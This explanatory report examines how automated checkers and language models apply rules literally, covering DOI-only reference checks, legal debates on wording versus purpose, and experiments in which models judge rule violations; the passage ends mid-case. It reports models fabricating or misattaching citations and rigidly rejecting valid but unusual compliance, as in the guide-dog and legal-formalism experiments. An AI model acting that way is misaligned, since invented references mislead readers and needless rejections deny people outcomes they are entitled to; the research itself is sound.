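# When AI systems apply rules literally and reject older or unusual forms of compliance

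## How a rule comes to be checked by a sign that goes out of date

Organisations often enforce a rule by looking for a visible sign that someone has followed it. A lender that wants reliable borrowers looks for past loans in a credit file. A website that wants to keep out abuse searches posts for banned words. Such signs are much easier to check than reliability or abuse, and software can check them at any scale. But the accepted signs change over time and differ between communities, so a system that accepts only the current sign rejects people who have fulfilled the rule's purpose. Computers have applied rules this way for decades, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make many of the same decisions.

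Scholarly references are a simple example. Universities and journals expect authors to make every claim traceable to a source. The rule's purpose is to let readers who doubt a claim look it up. A program cannot easily test whether a reader could find the source, so it checks for a working DOI instead. The DOI is the marker, the visible feature that a system checks as a sign of compliance.

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a string of characters that continues to identify a work even if its web address changes. It consists of 10 and a full stop, a four- or five-digit number, a slash and a suffix, according to Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025). Crossref is one of 12 agencies that register DOIs. A publisher gives an agency the work's title, authors, date and current web address. Anyone who then enters the DOI on the DOI Foundation's website is taken to the work's page, and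 the DOI is said to resolve to that page. For example, 10.1201/9781003455332 resolves to the page of a book called *Yak Milk*.

In its July 2026 position paper, *PIDs in research infrastructure policy*, Crossref told policymakers that persistent identifiers such as DOIs "are a means to an end". It compared them to barcodes, remarking that people do not come home from the supermarket and announce that they have bought 12 barcodes.

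### Four references and one check

Suppose a program checks a reference list with four entries: a recent journal article with a DOI, a history book from the 1930s without one, "Plato, *Republic* 514a", and a nonexistent article with a correctly formatted DOI. The journal article causes no trouble because its DOI leads the reader to it.

The book came out long before there were DOIs. According to the International DOI Foundation's *Introduction*, publishers announced the system at the Frankfurt Book Fair in 1997, and its first application, links between the citations in electronic articles, followed in 2000. A book from the 1930s can therefore have a DOI only if someone registered one decades later. A reader can still find the book in a library catalogue by its author, title, publisher and year.

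The Plato reference looks odder but works better. In 1578 the printer Henri Estienne, whose Latin name was Stephanus, published Plato's complete works in Geneva, with each page divided into five sections lettered a to e. Scholars still cite Plato by those pages almost universally, as Bernard Suzanne explains in *Quoting Plato*. Modern editions print the numbers in the margin, so a reader with any of them can find the passage. Suzanne (2001) lists where each dialogue begins and ends. In the *Republic*, 514a is the opening of Book VII. The reference also needs the dialogue's title, because Estienne restarted the numbering in each of his three volumes and the *Gorgias* has a 514a too.

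The book's details and the Stephanus number are functional equivalents of a DOI, meaning that they take a different form but serve the rule's purpose equally well. A program that looks only for a DOI rejects them anyway. This is a false rejection, in which the system judges that an item breaks the rule even though it meets the rule's purpose. (Researchers who look for fabrications call this a false positive because the system flagged a valid item, while those who grade answers tend to call it a false negative because the system failed a correct answer.) Literal application means deciding by a rule's wording or marker even when the rule's purpose supports the opposite decision. It has both defenders and critics in legal theory.

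Whether a program accepts the invented article depends on how much it checks. Crossref's *DOI-like strings and fake DOIs* describes the string 10.5454/JPSv1i220161014, which has the format of a DOI but was never registered and leads to an error message. A program that checks only the format accepts this string, while one that tries to resolve it does not. The paper also describes the DOI 10.5555/12345678, which passes both checks because Crossref registered it for testing. It resolves to a made-up article in the *Journal of Psychoceramics* by a fictitious author, Josiah Carberry. Such a reference is a false acceptance, an item that the system judges to comply even though it fails the rule's purpose.

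If "present" means that the DOI resolves, the entries sort as follows.

| | Purpose met: a reader can trace the claim | Purpose unmet: a reader cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Marker present | Recent article with a DOI (correct acceptance) | Invented article with a DOI that resolves to something else (false acceptance) |
| Marker absent | 1930s book; Plato, *Republic* 514a (false rejections) | Invented article with a DOI that does not resolve (correct rejection) |

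Language models produce a more ordinary version of Crossref's fake article. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe references in published papers that pair a plausible but non-existent title with an identifier for an unrelated work. Models can also meet a stated requirement with references that may not exist. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put 144 questions to four older models that had no access to the web. When they asked only for works from a set span of years, the share of GPT-4o's references that they could match to a real work fell from 23.5% to 1.9%, although only 0.1% of its references broke the date limit.

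A program can catch a borrowed DOI by comparing the title on the page it leads to with the title in the reference. That check still accepts a real article, cited with accurate details, that does not support the author's claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) places this kind of citation at the highest of its three levels of fabrication. Each extra step reduces false acceptances, but the 1930s book is still rejected at the first step because it has no DOI.

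Stricter checks can add false rejections. Crossref notes that some publishers use software that assigns DOIs automatically but then never register them, so the DOI printed on a real article leads to an error page. In the comments under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a reader proposed that journals require a link for every reference and treat any link that does not resolve as proof of fabrication. That rule would treat references to these real articles as fabricated. Another reader pointed out that the letter in *The Lancet* under discussion, which audited fabricated references, gave no DOIs in its own reference list.

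### How the accepted sign changes

Sometimes a new form replaces an old one, as the DOI did with the plain web address. Publishers' associations proposed the DOI system in 1996 because web addresses stop working when pages move, a problem called "linkrot", according to the International DOI Foundation's *Key Facts on Digital Object Identifier System*. An author who gave a web address in 1999 followed the usual practice of the time, and if the page hasn't moved, the address still leads to the source. A checker that requires a DOI still rejects the reference. Its builders could let it accept web addresses too, though at some risk, since anyone can make one up.

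Other records stay in their old form because nobody has paid to convert them. Crossref's *Fee update* reports that Crossref held 185 million records by July 2026, but that some archives, libraries and similar collections had said they couldn't afford registration. From January 2027 Crossref will charge nothing to register works that are more than two full years old. This should bring in many old books and articles, but probably not all of them. Someone still has to compile the details of each work and maintain a web page for the DOI to lead to, and a publisher that has closed can't do either. An old book may lack a DOI because nobody had the budget to register it, so a missing DOI is almost no evidence that the book doesn't exist.

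In some fields the old form persists because the people who use it have no reason to give it up. *OpenCitations Meta* (Massari, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 study by Gorraiz and colleagues in which almost 90% of publications in the sciences and social sciences had a DOI, against 50% in the arts and humanities. Those figures are ten years old, and the gap may have narrowed since. A classicist who cites Plato by Stephanus page, as in "*Republic* 514a", is following the current practice of the field, just as a chemist who cites by DOI is. A DOI for a modern translation would identify the whole volume rather than the passage, and it would be little use to a reader who owns a different translation. A checker tested only on chemistry papers could score very well and still reject the classicist's citations every time.

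### Where literalness enters

A system can reach a literal verdict because of the data it receives, the matching rule it runs, or a language model's reading of a written policy. Fixing one of these won't correct a fault in another, so it helps to find out which one caused the verdict.

The fault can be in the data, as it was at OpenCitations, a non-profit organisation that publishes data on which works cite which. Its indexes used to store a citation only if both works had an identifier from the same scheme. One index, COCI, required both to have a DOI, the best-known of these identifiers. The indexes therefore left out citations of the 1930s book or of Aristotle. A program that relied on such an index could not find those citations, however flexible its own rules were. Massari and colleagues built a new database to close this gap, and OpenCitations launched it in December 2022. It gives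 every document its own identifier, whether or not the document already has one from elsewhere.

Matching rules are literal in a different way, since they turn likeness into a number and cut it off at a threshold. Zhao and colleagues looked up each reference in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and scored every candidate they found:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

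Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, y is the agreement of the years, and v is the similarity of the journal or other venue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.85 meant "Existing", and a score of at least 0.60 but below 0.85 meant "Unresolved". A lower score, or a search that found no candidate, meant "Fabricated".

Suppose the databases hold only a 1990s reprint of the 1930s book, from another publisher. The title and author match and contribute 0.80. The year contributes nothing, because the rule gives half credit for a difference of one year and none for a larger one. Unless the publishers' names are similar, the book scores below 0.85 and the rule labels it "Unresolved". If the databases hold no edition at all, the rule labels it "Fabricated". The rule was reasonable for checking references that language models had generated, and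 the middle label lets a person review doubtful cases, but it would cause problems if someone used it on a historian's bibliography.

Topaz and colleagues measured how much a result can change when only the list of accepted markers changes. They asked 26 language models to supply missing references for passages from biomedical papers. They counted a reference as verifiable if its title matched a real paper and either a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, resolved to that paper. By this test, 30.9% of 24,518 responses were verifiable. When the researchers accepted only PubMed identifiers, the share fell to 18.0%, although the references were the same and the share with invented titles stayed at 55.4%.

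Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch in March 2026 that references "often do not include DOIs" and that simple tools can produce false positives, which this report calls false rejections. Researchers have begun to test such tools, as *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) does for references in survey papers on AI. Matching rules are also used to train language models. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, checks whether an answer is correct and so earns a reward. When a verifier rejects a correct answer, the error also affects later answers, because the reward shapes how the model responds.

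A language model can judge compliance without a formula of this kind. Someone gives it a written rule or rubric and an item, such as a student's essay, a social media post or another model's answer, and asks whether the item satisfies the rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) also lists scientific peer review and job application screening among the proposed uses. A language model judge could in principle apply the rule "every claim must be traceable to a source" and accept the Plato reference.

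Whether an older form complies depends largely on the policy's wording, however. If the policy asks for "a persistent identifier", a page number that scholars have used since 1578 could qualify, because it is persistent and identifies a passage. On a narrower reading, only a string from an official registry counts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings of a phrase and bypasses the discussion that people would normally have about it. One of their cases is an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", a phrase from a law the district had to follow. The Bible is a borderline case under that phrase, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't show.

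They argue that better definitions help only up to a point, because a term with one clear meaning can still have blurred edges. They describe a moderation process that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to a person when the verdicts disagree. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how often a model picks the narrow reading. A model that settled on too loose a reading would also be collapsing the ambiguity, but it would produce false acceptances instead of false rejections.

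The harm from any of these faults also depends on the base rate, which is the share of checked items that really break the rule. An audit reported by Retraction Watch found over 4,000 fabricated references among 97.1 million. When fabricated references are that rare, a checker that wrongly flags even a very small fraction of real references will mostly flag real ones.

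## Legal and philosophical arguments about when another form should count

Lawyers argued about applying rules literally long before software checked references. Much of the modern argument goes back to a few lines about a public park.

### The truck in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park to explain how general words can guide conduct. The rule plainly covers a car, while bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are open to debate. Hart thought a word like "vehicle" must have "a core of settled meaning", because otherwise nobody could use it to lay down a rule. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases in which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

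In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) replied to Hart by asking what he would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and neighbours who thought it an eyesore invoked the rule against vehicles. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, so on Hart's account it seems to belong to the core, but on its pedestal it won't run anyone over or disturb the peace. Fuller concluded that the car had been an easy case because of the rule's purpose, not the word "vehicle". Whether the rule is there for quiet or for safety, it must keep a noisy car out, so people consult the purpose without noticing that they do.

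His second example is closer to the problem of markers. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and the police bring two men before a judge. One was a passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., who was sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. A judge who looks only for sleep fines the passenger, which is a false rejection, and releases the man with the blanket, which is a false acceptance.

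Hart worried that rules would stop guiding anyone if their words had no stable meaning. Fuller thought this too gloomy, since judges interpret whole provisions and can usually see their purpose. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2008) separates Fuller's claim that nobody can ever apply a legal rule without considering its purpose from his claim that most judges in common law countries do consider it. Fuller's truck example weakly supports the first claim, because readers feel a conflict between wording and purpose only if they already understand that the wording covers the truck. The second claim is an empirical question, and researchers now put similar cases to language models as well as to people.

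A marker such as a DOI has almost no penumbra of unclear cases. The string either resolves or it doesn't, so it is immediately clear whether the 1930s history book meets a rule that requires one. Disputes about outdated markers are therefore usually about whether to follow a rule whose wording is clear.

### Why a rule misfires, and why people follow it anyway

Schauer's 1991 book *Playing by the Rules* uses a restaurant to show how a rule can fail to match its purpose. After a customer's dog barks and jumps about, the owner puts up a sign banning dogs to spare other diners a nuisance. The owner can't list every future nuisance, so the sign names a category that often goes with it. But the connection is only probable, so the sign needlessly excludes dogs that sleep quietly in a handbag and doesn't cover diners who shout into their phones. Better wording can reduce both kinds of error, but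 the only wording sure to eliminate them is "no nuisances", which leaves the staff to decide every case for themselves.

If a waiter lets in every quiet dog despite a "no dogs" sign, the sign no longer works as a rule. A rule makes a difference only when it conflicts with what the waiter would have decided without it, so anyone who wants a rule has to accept some results that look wrong in individual cases. Accepting them can still be rational, because waiters also make mistakes and may judge regulars' dogs more leniently than strangers' dogs.

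A little algebra shows where the balance lies. Say that the rule gives the wrong verdict in a share p of cases. A reviewer who decides by purpose corrects a share a of those mistakes but also overturns a share b of the right verdicts. The reviewer then errs in p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b of all cases, which is less than p only when

p > b / (a + b)

Take a reviewer who corrects 80% of the rule's mistakes and spoils 8% of its right verdicts, which puts the threshold at about 9%. If the rule is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer leaves 10 of those mistakes standing and adds 76 new ones, so it is better to follow the rule. Now suppose that the accepted sign has gone out of date and the rule is wrong in 300 cases. The same reviewer, with no more skill than before, makes 116 mistakes against the rule's 300. (This counts both kinds of error as equally bad, which they often aren't.)

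Schauer's defence of following rules thus depends on an error rate that can rise over time and differs between communities. By the 2016 figures from Gorraiz and colleagues, a DOI-only rule would wrongly reject roughly a tenth of real references in the sciences and half in the humanities. With the reviewer in the example, a chemistry journal would have about as much reason to enforce the rule strictly as not to, while a classics journal would clearly be wrong to do so.

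### From paper to electronic records

By the 1990s, merchants were exchanging contracts and certificates by computer, but many national laws required these documents to be in writing, signed or in the original. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for states to enact, adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996. UNCITRAL (1999) explains in the accompanying guide that the drafters chose a "functional equivalent approach" over stretching words such as "writing" to cover computer records. They listed the purposes the paper forms had served and asked what an electronic record would have to do to serve them.

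| Requirement | What the paper form did | What an electronic record must do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Gave evidence of an agreement, made the parties aware of its consequences, lasted, and let others read, copy and audit it | Remain accessible and usable for later reference |
| Signature | Identified a person and tied that person to the content; sometimes showed where the person had been, and when | Identify the person and show approval, by a method reliable enough for the purpose |
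| Original | Gave later holders confidence that nobody had altered the text | Offer reliable assurance that the content is complete and unaltered since its final form, and be capable of display |

The right-hand column is deliberately shorter than the middle one. UNCITRAL counted eleven reasons why laws require writing, and a computer record that had to satisfy all eleven would often fail, as would many paper documents. Some laws accept a pencil note as writing although anyone can erase it, and a fraudulent letter is still writing. The requirement for an "original" was harder to adapt, because the recipient of an electronic message always receives a copy. The drafters kept what mattered about an original, which was that its content had stayed the same.

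The guide's reasoning amounts to a procedure of six steps.

1. Identify the exact requirement, without adding stricter ones. "Writing" is less than "signed writing".
2. List what the old form did for the people who relied on it.
3. Choose the functions that this requirement needs, and drop those that the old form served only sometimes.
4. Turn them into a test that names no technology.
5. Decide how reliable the new method must be in the circumstances, without demanding more security than paper gave.
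6. Apply the test, and leave other legal questions to other rules.

Suppose a law requires a signature on any order above €5,000. A café owner emails her usual supplier an order for €6,000 of coffee and types "Maria Lopes" at the end. The law requires only a signature, with no further formality such as a witness (step 1). A signature in ink would have identified her, shown that she approved the order and perhaps suggested that she was in the shop that day (step 2). Only identity and approval matter for buying coffee (step 3). Those are the two functions in article 7 of the Model Law, which mentions neither ink nor software (step 4).

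The guide lists fourteen factors for step 5, including the size of the transaction, how often the parties trade, the customs of the business and the cost of other methods. Lopes has sent twenty orders from the same address and paid for all of them, so her typed name is reliable enough and counts as a signature (step 6). The contract's validity still depends on other law. The same typed name would probably fail at step 5 if the order were for €2 million and came from an address the supplier had never seen.

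Under this flexible approach, the supplier can't tell from the form alone whether the order counts as signed. UNCITRAL acknowledged that separate standards for each type of signature would give more certainty, but saw a risk of tying the law "to a given state of technical development". The approach doesn't always favour the new form, because states may exclude rules whose purpose depends on the physical object. For example, an e-mail to the buyer wouldn't satisfy a requirement to print a warning on a dangerous product.

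### Wills with something missing

Wills are a harder case because the person who could explain the document is dead. Under the English Wills Act of 1837, which shaped the law in America and Australia, a will must be written, signed by its maker and witnessed by two people present at the same time. In *Minimizing Probate-Error Risk*, Glover (2016) compares these formalities to a pregnancy test, which detects a hormone rather than an embryo. A court can't observe what a dead person intended, so it relies on the formalities as a marker of intent. Glover calls the refusal of a genuine will a false negative, or a false rejection in this report's terms.

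Courts have sometimes applied the formal requirements for wills literally. *Partial Harmless Error for Wills* (Horton, 2018) describes a Californian who wrote out a will by hand, as the law on unwitnessed wills required, but used a rubber stamp for the name of a house, Cragthorn. In 1920 the state's supreme court found the intent "obvious" but "beside the question", and rejected the will. Open Casebook's *Wills and Intestacy* reproduces *Stevens v. Casdorph*, a West Virginia case. In 1996 Homer Miller, an elderly man in a wheelchair, signed his will at a bank while a notary watched. The notary carried it across the lobby to two colleagues, who signed as witnesses although they hadn't seen Miller sign. Nobody alleged fraud. The trial judge upheld the will, but in 1998 the state's highest court ruled it invalid, siding with Miller's nieces, who stood to inherit without it.

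The trial judge had relied on an idea that the law professor John Langbein proposed in a 1975 article, *Substantial Compliance with the Wills Act*. Wendel (2017) quotes its central passage in *Wills Act Compliance and the Harmless Error Approach*. Langbein wanted a defect to lead to "a further inquiry" rather than to automatic invalidity. The court would ask whether the document expresses what the dead person wanted to happen to the property, and whether its form is close enough to the required one to serve the same purposes, which include providing evidence, making people think before they sign and protecting them from fraud. According to Wendel, the person who offers the will must prove the intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.

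Wendel complains that nobody can say how close is close enough. Queensland, Australia, enacted a version of the doctrine, but Langbein himself found that its courts read it so narrowly that it was nearly useless. South Australia had gone further in 1975 with a statute that dropped the question of closeness and let a court accept a defective document if there was no reasonable doubt that the deceased intended it as a will. Langbein studied the results and in 1987 recommended this approach, now called the harmless error rule, but with a lower standard of proof.

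The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute for American states, adopted the rule in 1990. Under section 2-503, the person who offers the document must prove "by clear and convincing evidence" that the deceased intended it to be a will. That standard is between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Anyone opposing the document doesn't have to prove that the defect mattered.

Substantial compliance concerns whether the unusual form did its job, while harmless error concerns whether the fact that the form was supposed to prove is true anyway. This difference also matters outside the law of wills. Substantial compliance seems the better model for references, because their job is to lead a reader to the source. An author who produces a copy of a book proves that it exists, but this doesn't help a reader whose reference lacks a title. Harmless error suits rules that require one thing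 only as evidence of another, such as a past loan as evidence that a borrower will repay.

Horton's main example shows how hard it can be to prove that someone meant a document to be a will. Gerard Caspary, a historian whose parents the Nazis had murdered at Auschwitz, typed a one-page "Last Will" in 2005 that left most of his estate to the Holocaust Museum in Washington. He told a lawyer the same plan the next day. But no one had witnessed the page, it gave the executors "5% (?)" of the estate, and Caspary never answered the lawyer's attempts to arrange a signing. He died in 2008. California's version of the harmless error rule took effect while his case was pending, a relative offered the page as a will, and the parties settled, with a share for the museum. Accepting the page might have carried out Caspary's settled wish, but it might also have given legal force to something he considered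 only a draft.

The harmless error rule has at least stayed useful as technology has changed. *Wills Without Signatures* (Horton, 2019) discusses people who leave their wills in e-mails, text messages and word-processing files, which can't carry an ink signature. A 1975 statute that listed acceptable substitutes would have left out all of these formats. Langbein called the enforcement of electronic wills "a completely unforeseen development", according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

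### The case for literal application

Even so, only ten American states had adopted the harmless error rule by 2018, and several of them had narrowed it. Legislators mostly feared that it would lead to many more lawsuits. There are also broader reasons to prefer literal application.

One argument for insisting on the required form is predictability. Fuller wrote in a 1941 article on contracts that form "offers channels for the legally effective expression of intention". Someone who wants a valid will knows to find two witnesses, and relatives can see that an unwitnessed one is invalid. But when the required form is out of date, predictability helps only the people who can still meet it. A historian can't register a DOI for a defunct publisher's book, and gains little from knowing in advance that the checker will reject it.

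A rule can keep most of the benefit by accepting the marker as enough without requiring it. UNCITRAL identifies a "two-tiered" approach to electronic signatures, in which the law gives many methods basic recognition and a few stronger legal effect. A reference checker could likewise accept a matching DOI at once and look for other evidence only when there isn't one.

Literal application also treats people alike, whereas discretion tends to reward those who know how to ask for it. Langbein and Waggoner (2010), in *Curing Execution Errors and Mistaken Terms in Wills*, favour the reforms but concede that they help "only if counsel sees the issue and brings it forward". Appeals against automated decisions have the same weakness. But an outdated marker already affects people unequally, because the chemist can comply by copying a string while the classicist can't comply at all. Equal treatment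 is therefore a reason to write the older form into the rule, so that the rule protects people who would never appeal.

Wendel objects that Langbein counts the drawbacks of leniency only if they are extreme, when the proper test is whether each additional will accepted is worth the extra work for courts and the carelessness that leniency may encourage. Horton examined 2,453 estates in Alameda County, California, from 2008 to 2010 and found that parties invoked the new, more lenient rule in only 5 of the 1,543 cases eligible for it. This eases the concern somewhat, but California still insisted on a signature, which keeps out many informal notes.

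South Australia's rule was broader. Langbein found 41 cases there up to 1986, only three of which were really contested, but a later study by Stephanie Lester found 32 in 2005 and 2006 alone. With an outdated marker, there are more doubtful items to examine and more false rejections to prevent. Literal checking may seem to save more time than it does, because the minutes it saves the operator can take the historian an afternoon of writing to the editor.

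Excusing defects in a will also creates a risk of pretexts. A Temple Law School summary of an article by Jane Baron points out that the evidence for excusing a defect comes from outside the will, after its maker has died. In South Australia, a clumsy 1994 amendment dropped the requirement that the deceased intended the document itself to be a will. A court then accepted a "Will Instruction Sheet" from a woman who had died before seeing her solicitor's draft, and Parliament tightened the law in 2000.

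Fraud is a danger with references too, since anyone can invent a book from the 1930s and nobody would expect it to have a DOI. An alternative form therefore needs its own check, such as a library catalogue. But applying a rule literally protects less against fraud once cheats learn to produce the required marker. A careful forger of a will supplies two witnesses, and a fabricated reference can use a real DOI, while an honest author with an unusual reference still fails.

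The argument about power is the strongest. Wendel asks whether a court rewrites the statute when it waives witnesses that the legislature made compulsory. Purposes are easier to dispute than words, and an official who may appeal to them can pass off a personal preference as interpretation. A language model judge raises the same concern on a larger scale, since it may settle thousands of cases on a reading that the policy's writers never chose.

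This is a good reason for the people who wrote the rule to update the marker, as South Australia and California did by statute, but a weaker reason to keep rejecting people until then. Article 5 of the Model Law takes a middle course by barring anyone from denying legal effect to information "solely on the grounds" that it is electronic. A reference checker built on that principle could report that an entry has no DOI, but it would need another reason to reject the entry.

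## Experiments on how language models weigh wording against purpose

Fuller thought that people consult a rule's purpose without noticing. Researchers can test this by writing cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict, then asking people whether anyone broke the rule, and they can give the same cases to a language model. The results so far look contradictory. In one set of experiments, models took account of purpose roughly as people do. In others, models followed the law more strictly than real judges, with little regard for anything else.

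### The guide dog and the monkey

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) ran five experiments on 13 models. For comparison, they recruited 120 people and used the answers of 115. The first experiment used four rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting wild animals. Each rule came with its purpose. The restaurant's owner, for example, wanted to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. Each rule had four cases, in an original version that had been online for some time and a new version written for the experiment.

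| Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? | Original case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joe brings an unruly dog | Vicky brings a noisy dog |
| Yes | No | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| No | Yes | Bill brings a naughty monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| No | No | Steve has a dinner meeting with colleagues | Josh takes a friend to lunch |

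Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person "broke the rule". Someone who reads the sign literally will say that Derek broke it and Bill didn't, while someone who looks only at the purpose will say the opposite. The restaurant makes a false rejection if it turns Derek away and a false acceptance if it seats Bill and the monkey.

Averaged over the four rules, breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the original cases and 2.78 in the new ones. The experiment used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. All four responded to both wording and purpose. Breaking the wording raised their ratings by 3.08 to 4.2 points in the original cases and 2.62 to 3.54 in the new ones. Defeating the purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.56 points in the original cases and 2.43 to 3.19 in the new ones.

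Nunes and colleagues wrote the new cases to rule out memorisation. A model might have seen the guide dog story and people's answers to it in its training data, but it can't have seen the story of Louis and the service dog, which they wrote after the models' training data ended. They matched the two sets closely and expected no difference between them, but both people and models gave the wording less weight in the new cases. The shift was small for people, and nobody knows which detail caused it, but it is hard to see how the models could have copied it from published answers.

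### Which consideration wins

A model can respond to purpose and still follow the wording whenever the two conflict. Each effect above is averaged over both levels of the other factor, so the wording effect minus the purpose effect equals the average rating for cases like Derek's minus the average for cases like Bill's. In the original cases, every model's wording effect was larger than every model's purpose effect, so all four rated people like Derek as worse rule-breakers, on average, than people like Bill. In the new cases, the two effects were much closer.

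Another experiment allows a direct comparison between the models and people. In a study that Flanagan and other colleagues published in 2023, participants had to answer yes or no, either within 4 seconds or after waiting 15 seconds. Nunes and colleagues gave the same cases to the four models and told them about the time limit, although it couldn't change how long they computed. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each group found a violation when only the wording was broken than when only the purpose was defeated. The figures for people are calculated from the published effects.

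| | 4 seconds | 15-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71 | 74 |

People with no time to think treated the guide dog and the monkey almost alike, and became more literal when they had to wait. The researchers propose that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. Gemini's results were within or near the human range. Claude 3 Opus was far more literal than people in either condition, finding a violation in 89% of the wording-only cases under the 4-second instruction and in 98% under the other. In the first experiment, however, purpose had moved its ratings by at least 1.7 points.

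A later experiment tested four newer and smaller models: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Wording and purpose both still affected the ratings throughout, and wording always had the larger effect. The models' average ratings also correlated closely with people's (median about 0.91).

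That correlation is less reassuring than it sounds, because in half the cases wording and purpose agree and almost any reader gets them right. In the study with time limits, the people who had to wait showed a wording effect of 0.657 and a purpose effect of 0.242, on a scale where 0 is no and 1 is yes. Suppose that a program ignores purpose entirely and reports a violation whenever the wording is broken. If the two effects simply add up, its correlation with those people's average answers across the four types of case is

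0.657 / √(0.657² + 0.242²) ≈ 0.94

A model's answers could therefore correlate highly with human answers even if it applied rules completely literally. The separate effect of purpose is better evidence that models take purpose into account, and cases like Derek's show how much purpose affects the verdict.

Models also vary less than people do. Even after the researchers adjusted each model's randomness setting to match the spread of human answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus showed only about half that spread. People would probably disagree about the guide dog, so Derek might get in on another day, but a model that decides against him will usually do so again.

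### More reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort goes into it. Nunes and colleagues tested whether models that reason for longer are more likely to notice what a rule is for. They used five models from 2025 and 2026 at low, medium and high effort, with 60 runs at each level.

GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change with more reasoning effort. The publicly downloadable GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low effort. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the wording fell from 0.792 at low effort to 0.691 at high effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. These two models became slightly less literal with more reasoning, whereas people become more literal when they have to wait.

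The change in Claude Sonnet 5 is modest, and with 60 runs per level the experiment could have missed small changes in the other models. In a small sample of written reasoning that the researchers read, the models tended to focus on the rule's wording even where only its purpose mattered, and few passages mentioned what the rule was for. An operator probably can't reduce false rejections just by raising the effort setting.

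### When the task is to apply the law

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report a much starker result from six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a legal rule conflicted with the just outcome. The human participants balanced the two. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their stated reasons, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules.

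Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. The models became somewhat less formalist, meaning less inclined to follow the law regardless of consequences, when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide. They were still far more rigid than people.

Models are sometimes strict without being told to be. On the research page *AI and the Law*, Katz describes related experiments on contracts in which one party suffers hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right.

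Other researchers have repeated experiments first run on American federal judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A military commander had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the aid was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half the runs included a precedent that supported the conviction, and half included one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four resulting versions 25 times.

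In the original experiment, by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, the defendant's character swayed the 31 judges, but the precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o's decisions instead followed the precedent, with no detectable effect from the defendant's character. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did, a rough figure because each group had few judges. GPT-4o's decisions were closer to those of law students in a follow-up study.

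Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still made no significant difference, although the effect of precedent disappeared. They asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, who would let moral and practical consequences shape the decision, it still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons. Sympathy had a significant effect only when they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

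In their second replication in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a car accident dispute from an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann. The injured passenger's pain and other non-economic losses came to $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law didn't limit them, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. The court sat in Wyoming in half the versions and in South Dakota in the other half. Wyoming has a simple rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived.

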